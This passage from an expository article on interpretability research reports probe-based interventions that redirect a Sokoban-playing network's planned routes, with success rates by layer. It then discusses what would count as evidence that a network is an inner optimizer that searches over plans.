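Finally, they altered the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the player normally took the short one. During play, they added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. An alteration counted as a success if the player then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes. These are the success rates in percent for each of the network's three layers:

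| Alteration | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, untrained probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The network therefore uses these representations to choose its moves. A probe alone would be weaker evidence, since a network may contain information it never uses. Arghal and colleagues got less clear evidence for the map they read from a language model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a more detailed account of planning in a Sokoban network, and traces the network's failure on one level to a plan that fades and can't grow beyond 10 to 15 squares.

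The evidence that Bush and colleagues' network evaluates its plans is mostly examples, and is weaker than the evidence that it follows them. They also didn't locate an explicit objective by which the network ranks routes, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer requires. Their network learned from rewards, whereas a return-conditioned network learns from recorded actions and could represent a whole route because the recorded players tended to follow it to the end. Redirecting such a network by altering the represented route would then show only that it had switched to copying a different route. A more telling test would leave the represented routes alone and change the return the network predicts for one of them. If the network searches, it should switch to whichever route now best serves its objective, even if the recorded players rarely took it.

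*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes evidence about behavior, about what a network's activity represents, and about whether the network uses those representations. For language models that act as agents, evidence about representations and their use is still mostly missing.
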